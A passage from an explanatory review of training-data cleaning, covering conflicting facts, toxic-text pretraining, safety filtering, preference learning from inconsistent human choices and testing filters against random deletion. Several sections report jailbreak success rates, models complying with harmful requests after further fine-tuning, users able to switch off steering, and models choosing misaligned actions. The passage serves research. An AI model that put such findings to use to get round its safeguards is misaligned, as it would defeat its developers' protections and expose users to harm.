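Later training can also reverse the result. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the two models gave the remembered capital only 18 and 21 percent of the time. In another test with invented biographies, a model pretrained without contradictions learned to rely on its confident memories after a short second stage of training that included contradictions. A developer might therefore be able to clean the pretraining text and teach this skill afterwards.

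Newer models fit the pattern only partly. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally relied more on memory, as in Pythia, but only 17 of the 31 clearly relied more on memory for countries that people write about more often. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so these models may know even obscure countries well enough that frequency no longer matters. Fouilhé and colleagues also note that they estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

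Post-training had inconsistent effects. On capitals, it reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by an average of 10 percentage points but increased that of Ministral-3 Instruct models by 41 points. Rewording the question changed one model's reliance on memory by 95 points. Pretraining text is therefore one of several influences on how a current model handles a conflict, and possibly not the largest.

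### Adding toxic text on purpose

Toxic text is a more obvious candidate for removal than a wrong birthday. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether including some in the training data benefits a model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between zero and 25 percent of the total.

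They then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful answers, with DPO, and with steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent toxic text. An automated scorer rated toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Language loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

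| Intervention | ToxiGen: clean / toxic | RealToxicityPrompts: clean / toxic | Language loss: clean / toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
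| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model without intervention, but less toxic with any of these interventions. The comparison is complicated, though, because medium and strong steering damaged its language ability more than the clean model's (last column).

A fairer comparison is between settings that did similar damage. Medium steering of the toxic model gave a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean one gave 2.88. At these settings, the toxic model scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is clearer at lower strengths, where weak steering of the toxic model beat medium steering of the clean one on both sets of prompts and did less damage.

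With steering, toxicity fell as the forum's share of the pretraining data rose to 10 percent, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the results were about equally good at 10 and 15 percent and worse at 20.

### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues propose that a model which has read more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

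E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. If the directions for toxicity and slang had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would also push it 8 units away from slang. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units away from slang.

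In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, patterns that were rare in the data had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added more examples of them. For Olmo-1B, they measured entanglement indirectly by training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, one of the model's small processing units. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25 percent toxic text than in the clean one. More importantly, more heads had very high accuracy, and steering acts on the most accurate heads. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the toxic model was also trained on more text in total.

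The researchers also tried to break the models' safeguards with an automated attack. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the toxic one. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

The tradeoff looks worse for a developer who releases a model's weights for anyone to download and modify. Users could switch off the steering, which would leave them with the more toxic of the two models.

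### Filtering that weakened refusals

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem with strict filtering. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals, the researchers then trained the models further on mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

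| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why some content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, keeping only text with a score of 0 is very strict and also deletes mildly sensitive material, such as some accounts of historical violence. A filter that removed only the worst text might not have the same effect. The improvements in the lower rows came from adding text, not from leaving the raw harmful pages in.

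### Filtering that made models safer

Filtering has worked best in attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. This must have removed many harmless documents, but the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

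The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted this through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless test case. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens within them. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, while deleting documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30.

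They also trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with hidden tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The model trained with deleted documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so the filtering method can matter as much as whether the data is filtered at all.

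Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the research on toxicity, because a model only has to detect words it rarely saw in training to refuse medical questions. Toxic remarks are mostly made of ordinary words, so a model has to learn what makes the combination offensive. Consistent with this, the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

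O'Brien and colleagues offer a related explanation. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily work it out. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from many sources. They attacked models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that filtering out harmful text had not consistently made those models harder to corrupt.

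Filtering has also improved behaviour, though, so the distinction between knowledge and behaviour isn't sharp. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained without web text about AI chose misaligned actions less often. Adding synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 percent of the training tokens, helped far more. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting the toxic parts of a text collection substantially reduced the toxicity of models trained on it, though their writing was slightly worse.

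The benefits of filtering may also fade. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that later training on only safe pictures made image generators produce more unsafe ones. In the larger of its training sets, the model trained without unsafe pictures had the largest increase, from 16.6 to 25.3 percent unsafe output.

### Keeping harmful text but adding comments

Another option is to leave harmful text in and teach the model how to judge it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, including all those a classifier had rated harmful. Each reflection evaluated the preceding text against a written set of principles. The resulting 3-billion-parameter models resisted attempts to make them comply with harmful requests better than both a model trained on the unfiltered text and one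 trained with the harmful documents removed.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents. The model then followed the principles about as poorly as one that had never seen the reflections. So the harmful text seems to have been useful, as long as it came with commentary. The approach takes more compute than deletion, because another language model has to write millions of reflections.

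### Removing duplicate web pages

The web contains many copies of the same page, and unlike repeated preference judgements, these copies are rarely independent opinions. The Beam developers remove the duplicates to make the model less likely to memorise passages word for word.

Kim and colleagues warn that extensive deduplication could make models worse at handling conflicting sources, but they didn't test any deduplication method. Their documents repeated information in two differently worded paragraphs about the same person, and a program that deletes copied pages would keep both.

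Deduplication is more likely to affect how often each fact appears. Suppose a famous person's birthday is on 1,000 pages, 900 of them copies, and an obscure person's is on one. Removing the copies reduces the ratio from 1,000:1 to 100:1. That is still a large skew, so ordinary deduplication probably does little harm of this kind. Balancing the data so that every topic appears equally often would be riskier.

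### What small models can tell us about large ones

Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that filters that remove knowledge worked better as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a second study that found the same trend up to 5 billion. But current frontier models are much larger, and they often have search tools that could supply the missing facts.

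Small experiments can also miss benefits. Minder and colleagues' reflections raised the share of safe choices on moral dilemmas they had not trained for by about 2 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 18 points in one with 3 billion. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

The 10 percent figure for toxic text is the least likely to carry over. That model was trained on about 22 billion tokens, including roughly 2 billion from 4chan. If only 0.1 percent of a 36-trillion-token collection were toxic, it would still contain 36 billion toxic tokens. That might be enough for a model to represent toxicity distinctly without adding more, but it depends on whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The experiment doesn't show which, because both rose together.

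## Learning human values from inconsistent choices

In the biography experiments, a few contradictions taught a language model when to rely on its memory. A person's contradictory choices can also be useful, because they can show how strong the person's preferences are. Suppose Ana slightly prefers response A to response B, and Ben strongly prefers it. If neither ever made a mistake, both would always choose A, and we couldn't tell whose preference was stronger. But people tend to make more mistakes when two options seem close, so Ana will sometimes choose B, while Ben almost never will.

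Under the logistic rule behind the Bradley–Terry model, if A is worth 1 more than B to Ana, she picks A 73 percent of the time. If A is worth 5 more than B to Ben, he picks it 99.3 percent of the time. If a developer removes their choices of B as mistakes, both pick A 100 percent of the time in the remaining data, and the developer can no longer tell who cares more.

### When removing mistakes changes the winner

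Suppose 60 percent of people gain 1 from seeing A instead of B, and the other 40 percent lose 5. These numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for a person. On average, A is worse:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

If everyone chooses without error, A still wins 60 percent of the comparisons, because each person's vote counts the same however much is at stake. If choices follow the logistic rule, the people who gain from A choose it 73.1 percent of the time, and the people who lose choose it 0.7 percent of the time:

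0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.44

A now wins only 44 percent of the choices, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels scores B higher, and B is better on average. Some methods of cleaning the choices can undo this. The table assumes that one person's repeated answers are independent draws from the logistic rule.

| What the developer does | Share of choices for A | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|
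| Keeps every choice | 44% | B |
| Asks each person five times and keeps the most common answer | 53% | A |
| Removes every mistake | 60% | A |
| Asks each person twice and drops those who contradict themselves | 42% | B |

Perfect label cleaning would therefore pick the worse response. Dropping people who contradict themselves would pick the better one, because people with little at stake contradict themselves more often and so are dropped more often. People who lose from A make up 40 percent of the original group but 52 percent of those who remain.

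The result also depends on how noisy the choices are. If everyone chose twice as precisely, as though all the utilities had doubled, A would win 53 percent. If everyone chose ten times less precisely, A would win about 47 percent, and each person's effect on the vote would be almost proportional to what they had at stake. But this much noise makes the result harder to detect. At 44 percent for A, it would take about 290 votes to put the result two standard errors from a tie, compared with about 870 at 47 percent.

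### Comparing one person's loss with another's gain

The most important assumption in this example is that we can compare utilities between people, so that one person's loss of 5 is five times as large as another's gain of 1. Choices can't establish this, because under the logistic rule a person's behaviour depends on the utility multiplied by how precisely they choose. Someone who loses 1 but chooses five times as precisely as everyone else behaves exactly like someone who loses 5. If the whole 40 percent lost only 1 but chose that precisely, A would be better by 0.2 on average, but the votes would still favour B.

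The example also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, that the raters resemble the people who will use the model, and that the average is the right goal. A developer who thinks the majority should decide would want A.

Even if all these assumptions hold, pooled votes can favour the wrong response. If 70 percent of people gain 1 unit of utility from response A over the alternative and 30 percent lose 5, A wins 51 percent of the choices although its average effect is −0.8. A would also win 51 percent if everyone gained 0.055 from it, so we could not distinguish the two populations from anonymous votes on this pair, however many we collected. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that if there are at least two types of user, no method can reliably learn to rank options by their average utility without some information about the raters.

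Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can cost. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let β measure how precisely people choose (it isn't the penalty in DPO). If each user makes only one comparison, then for any method there are cases where the best option has about D times the average utility of what the method picks:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

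When β is 5, D is about 2.5. The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference changes the votes only slightly more than a fairly strong one. Suppose 20 percent of people value one option at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80 percent value that option at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every option then wins half its comparisons, although the first has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08.

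These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF can do worse than this limit, especially when a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback never does worse than the limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix would beat in a vote.

Response times, like mistakes, can show how much people care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a person gathers evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce faster decisions. In the 60/40 example, the people who lose 5 would decide more than twice as fast as those who gain 1. The method weights each vote by its response time, and the average of the weighted votes approaches the average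 utility even if each person votes only once. On simulated data and on real choices between earlier and later rewards, the method did as well as a version that was given the threshold. A method that used only the votes levelled off at a wrong answer.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person would appear to care little. A developer would also have to separate the time people spend reading chatbot responses from the time they spend deciding. The standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can apply the method to them now.

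### Biases that reveal more than perfect choices

People are also inconsistent in systematic ways. For instance, they don't plan far enough ahead, or they overestimate their chances of success. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether such biases make it harder to infer what someone wants. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true values.

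The researchers created 20 small decision problems, each with ten states, two possible actions and 64 possible sets of rewards. A simulated person with one of eight biases acted for up to 30 steps. A learner that knew the bias then calculated how likely each set of rewards was. For seven of the eight biases, the learner identified the true rewards better, for at least one strength of the bias, than it could by watching a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias that distorts how people perceive gains and losses.

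A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the preferences were, so the learner typically gave the true set a probability of 25 percent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the learner then typically gave the true set 50 percent. A developer who deleted the off-road driving as an obvious mistake would have removed the behaviour that revealed the preference.

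The benefit depends on knowing the bias. A learner that treated biased behaviour as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, the probabilities it started with. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away, a learner that assumes random noise will conclude that the person values the two about equally. In many cases, though, the learner did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

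Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the learner's model of the person has to be. They proved that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. But the proof relies on a person who behaves oddly at exactly the points the learner observes. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the rewards is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, where c measures how sharply the behaviour singles out one set of rewards. A more accurate model of the person therefore lowers this upper bound. Some simple navigation problems violate the condition, but small model errors caused only small reward errors in the researchers' experiments, including one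 with people playing a moon-landing game.

### Behaviour that fits opposite values

In real life, the learner has to infer the bias and the values from the same behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, attempted this for people who give in to temptation. Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to them today. Yet the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

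In one test, the model was given data on three trips in which a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A method that treats inconsistency as noise infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model also allowed for the possibility that the person might set out for the café but give in to temptation when passing the doughnut shop. It assigned a 59 percent probability to the person really preferring the café. A filter that removed the inconsistent choice would have deleted the only café visit.

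The 59 percent figure is weak evidence and depends on how likely the researchers assumed random mistakes to be. In a separate experiment, people who saw similar paths and earlier signs that the person liked the café rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but people's inferences may be wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person as a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Many pairs fit any behaviour perfectly, including these:

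| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they did | Without any mistakes |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits |
| To avoid everything they did | By always picking the worst option |

More data doesn't help, because all three pairs predict the same actions in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, also fails here. All three pairs are about as simple as a description of the behaviour itself. And whatever the true pair is, reversing both the wants and the planner gives another pair of similar complexity, in which the person wants the opposite.

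The argument about reversal is convincing. The researchers argue less convincingly that the true explanation is more complex than the ones in the table. They say that human biases are complicated and that nobody has found a simple theory of them, but the true explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest one that generates what people do.

If the argument is right, a learner needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake that it can't get from observation. People make such assumptions all the time. For example, most would call it an error if the last digits of someone's social security number affected how much they paid for chocolate, as they did in one well-known experiment. Defining an annotation error as a label the rater would withdraw on reflection also involves such an assumption, because it treats the later judgement as more reliable than the earlier one.

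### Hidden context and the Borda count

A system that learns from many people must also combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that standard reward models combine them in a way their developers may not have intended. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the training data, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. In their example, an admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for low-income students. Most users are well off and mildly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant, which badly hurts the few who need it.

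The researchers prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This makes the ranking depend on which other responses are in the data. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often. In every case in the next table, 60 percent of people prefer A to B and nobody makes mistakes. The cases differ only in the positions of three other responses.

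| Ranking by 60% of people | Ranking by 40% of people | Borda count of A | Borda count of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E, A | 60% | 85% |
| A, C, D, E, B | B, A, C, D, E | 90% | 40% |

In the first row, B wins because the minority puts three responses between B and A, which suggests they feel strongly. The Borda count can therefore pick up some strength of preference without any noise. But it measures strength by the number of responses in between, which depends on what the developer chose to include. If the developer deleted C, D and E from the first row, A would win 60 to 40.

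Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where pooling is safe. The reward model ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from that average have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the first condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

Raters can also exploit the Borda count. Someone who wants response A to win can mark its main rival below responses they like even less. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can be dangerous if the most extreme views are harmful.

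Researchers tested the effect of hidden context, meaning information that influences raters' choices but is missing from the training data, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the low end of that range, so a response that one set of raters would like and the other would hate scored badly. This cut the rate to 13 percent, while accuracy at picking the more helpful response fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The labels contradicted each other because the two sets of raters were answering different questions, so deleting the less common answer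 would have been a mistake. Recording which instruction each rater had received would also have removed much of the problem.

### More than one acceptable answer

Asking people to pick a single best response can make them seem to disagree more than they do. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues had 20 people in Malaysia judge chatbot responses to 107 prompts on local topics. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two people, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response that most raters accepted. The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others say 1963, when it joined other territories to form Malaysia.

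The 79 percent figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting that many at random would still have given about 80 percent of prompts two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, because some of the discarded responses had coherent local or practical justifications. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and a real one would score the runners-up instead of discarding them. Still, if raters had to choose between 1957 and 1963, they would appear to disagree even if they all accepted both answers.

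### Answers that express no preference

Every argument so far for keeping inconsistent choices rests on the assumption that the person has a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often don't have one, so keeping their answers preserves nothing. They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, had formed an opinion on the spot in 14, and seemed to hold a genuine but unsettled view in only one. They recommend excluding answers that reflect no real preference or giving them less weight, and asking better questions to deal with opinions formed on the spot.

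These numbers describe only the inconsistent ratings. The classification is also partly circular, since the researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting. A large inconsistency doesn't prove that a preference is absent. One person rated the harm of two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. That person probably had a view about sabotaging reactors but reacted to the wording.

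Other evidence suggests that people may not hold on to their choices for long. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and explain why. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't report the swap in 91 percent of these trials. One person praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. But the page didn't show the two responses side by side, so people may have forgotten their choice or trusted the page. Some gave reasons that matched their original choice, which suggests that the choice wasn't arbitrary.

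Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference. But an answer given without any preference can look the same as a meaningful one. In the 60/40 example, suppose a fifth of the votes come from people with no preference. If they choose at random, A's share rises only from 44 to 45 percent and B still wins. If they all pick the longer response and that happens to be A, its share rises to 55 percent. Asking the same question twice would expose many of the random voters, but not those who always pick the longer response, since they would give the same answer both times.

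Empty answers may also be most common when the choice is close. Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the clearest pairs left most of it intact. Reversing every close label is much harsher than random clicking, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage empty answers do. But it does suggest that close pairs matter and that a developer should check their labels before trusting or deleting them.

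### Whose judgement each approach counts

The three restaurant visits lead to different conclusions depending on the method. Deleting the odd one out leaves only doughnuts. Pooling the visits favours doughnuts by two to one, and modelling temptation slightly favours the café.

When bad labels are deleted, whoever defines "bad" decides which labels the model learns from. If the developer removes only labels that raters have withdrawn, the raters keep control of their own answers. Filtering by agreement lets the majority decide, and filtering by consistency favours people with firm views. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, people with firm views also rated more strictly.

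Because pooling counts every vote equally, someone who labels 500 items has 50 times the influence of someone who labels ten, and people outside the pool have none. The mix of raters therefore affects the result, as it did when women and men rated toxicity differently. Pooling also gives extra influence to people who choose decisively, whether they care more or are more careful.

Modelling inconsistent choices relies on a theory of how people make mistakes, and whoever writes the theory decides whether a choice reflects temptation or a real preference. A developer could therefore explain away choices they dislike. But modelling doesn't require deleting any data, so if the developer keeps the original choices and the raters' identities, someone with a different theory can reanalyse them.

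## Testing a cleaning step before adopting it

Developers can test whether a filter helps on their own data by training one model on the full dataset and another on the cleaned one, then comparing the two on cases like those expected in use. The result depends a good deal on what else they compare and how they build the test set.

### Comparing the filter with random deletion

Cleaning changes both which examples remain and how many. To separate these effects, the developer can train a third model, as a control, after deleting the same number of examples at random. If the filter removes 12,000 of 100,000 examples, the control is trained on a random 88,000. If the cleaned model beats the control, the filter chose which examples to delete better than chance would. Cleaning helps overall only if the cleaned model also beats the model trained on all 100,000 examples.

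All three models should get the same number of training updates, because a smaller dataset otherwise means shorter training, as it did in the PrefCleanBench experiments. The developer should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, since two runs on the same data can differ by more than the filter's effect.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang ran this kind of control in *Confident Learning* (2019; journal version 2021). They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and deleted 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training images that their method had flagged. They compared each result with deleting the same number of images at random, averaging over five runs. Deleting flagged images did better in nearly all the comparisons. It also did slightly better than training on the full dataset, even when it removed about 10 percent of the images.

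It is important to test deleting different shares of the data because a detector is usually most reliable on the examples it scores as most suspect. Deleting the top 2 percent might help while deleting the next 10 percent does harm. The developer should choose the share using one set of cases and measure the final result on another, because a setting may look best on the first set only by chance.

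Random deletion can be hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of choosing training examples for language models by their difficulty, and random choice was consistently competitive and often the best. Accuracy mostly levelled off by the time the models had half the data. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many selection methods did worse than random choice when they had to pick large datasets from large pools. These methods are designed to find useful examples, not wrong labels, so the results aren't evidence against label cleaning. But if a filter deletes a third of the data without lowering accuracy, the reason may only be that the data was repetitive.

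### An invented example: clear and contested comments

Suppose a model decides which comments to take down from a website. Raters agree on 80 percent of the comments it will see and disagree on the rest. The developer considers dropping every training comment that raters disagreed on. To test this, the developer has experienced moderators discuss each test comment and treats their decision as the right answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

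| Training data | Accuracy on clear cases | Accuracy on contested cases | Accuracy on the deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 94% | 64% | 88% |
| Filtered dataset | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Random deletion of the same size | 93% | 62% | 86.8% |

If the developer also drops contested comments from the test set, the filter seems to raise accuracy from 94 to 95 percent. On the mix that the model will actually meet, accuracy falls:

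Full dataset: 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 64 = 88

Filtered dataset: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87

The filter still does slightly better than random deletion, so a developer who compared it only with that control would adopt it by mistake. But the control does help explain the nine points lost on contested comments. About two come from having less data, and the other seven come from the choice of which comments to delete.

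Whether the filter is worth using depends on how common contested cases are. If they make up a share c of the total, the change in overall accuracy, in points, is

(1 − c) × 1 − c × 9 = 1 − 10c

The filter therefore helps if fewer than 10 percent of comments are contested, so it could suit a website about gardening but harm one about politics.

Separate figures for contested cases also make the damage easier to detect. In a test of 2,000 comments, the filtered model would get 16 more clear comments right and 36 fewer contested ones, a net loss of 20. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 200 of the comments. Chance would then typically produce a difference of about 14, so the overall loss might be luck. If 80 of those 200 comments are contested, chance would typically produce a difference of about 9 among them, so a loss of 36 is very unlikely to be luck.

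### Breaking down the results

The test cases should be a random sample from deployment, drawn before any filtering. Several people should label each case, so that the developer can report results by how much the raters agreed and by the group that a case concerns or comes from. Reporting by group matters even when a deletion rule looks neutral. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that discarding records with missing entries can bias a sample and so affect fairness.

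Cleaning can also change accuracy on rare and common cases in opposite directions. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied systems that choose the meaning of a word in context, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They had GPT-5.5 relabel a standard training collection of 226,036 words, then retrained three older systems without changing anything else. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test words used in a less common meaning, but fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in their most common meaning. The old labels had apparently assigned the most common meaning too often.

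To check calibration, the developer can compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. Kurniawan and colleagues propose a score called soft accuracy, which adds up the overlap between the two:

soft accuracy = Σ<sub>k</sub> min(P<sub>k</sub>, Q<sub>k</sub>)

Soft accuracy compares P<sub>k</sub>, the share of people who chose answer k, with Q<sub>k</sub>, the model's probability for it, and adds up the smaller of the two for each answer. If seven out of ten raters prefer response A, a model that assigns A a probability of 70 percent scores 1, while a model that assigns it 99 percent scores 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.71. Some other scores penalize errors too lightly. When people split evenly and a model predicts 20 and 80 percent, soft accuracy is 0.7, but a common score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence is above 0.9.

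If the model will face reworded questions or deliberate attacks, the test should include them too. The filter that Gokhale and colleagues tried on language inference improved results on new datasets but worsened them on other tests, so a single test would have been misleading.

### When errors in the test set hide a benefit

Test labels come from people too, and their mistakes can make a useful cleaning step look useless. In a task with two answers, suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a will then have a measured accuracy of

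a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + a × (1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10 percent of test labels wrong, a real gain of five points shows up as four.

Errors that follow the same pattern in the training and test data are worse, because learning them can raise a model's test score. In another invented example, raters always mislabel one kind of comment, which makes up 10 percent of both datasets. The uncleaned model repeats the mistake on 80 percent of these comments and the cleaned model on only 20 percent. Both get 90 percent of the other comments right. The uncleaned model's measured accuracy is 89 percent and the cleaned model's is 83 percent. With correct test labels, the uncleaned model would score 83 percent and the cleaned model 89 percent.

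Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning to flag suspect labels, then had online workers check them, or a sample of them in the largest sets. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, and about 6 percent in ImageNet. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th when scored against the corrected labels instead of the wrong ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

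The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labels. But they used ResNet-50 to find the suspect ImageNet labels, and counted a label as correctable only when workers agreed with the suggested replacement. This probably favoured ResNet-50 and similar models, including ResNet-18, so the reversal may overstate the effect.

Philippov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that test errors can hide the benefit of better training labels. They scored the same retrained systems against three versions of the test labels. The table shows how many points of accuracy the systems gained from training on GPT-5.5's labels.

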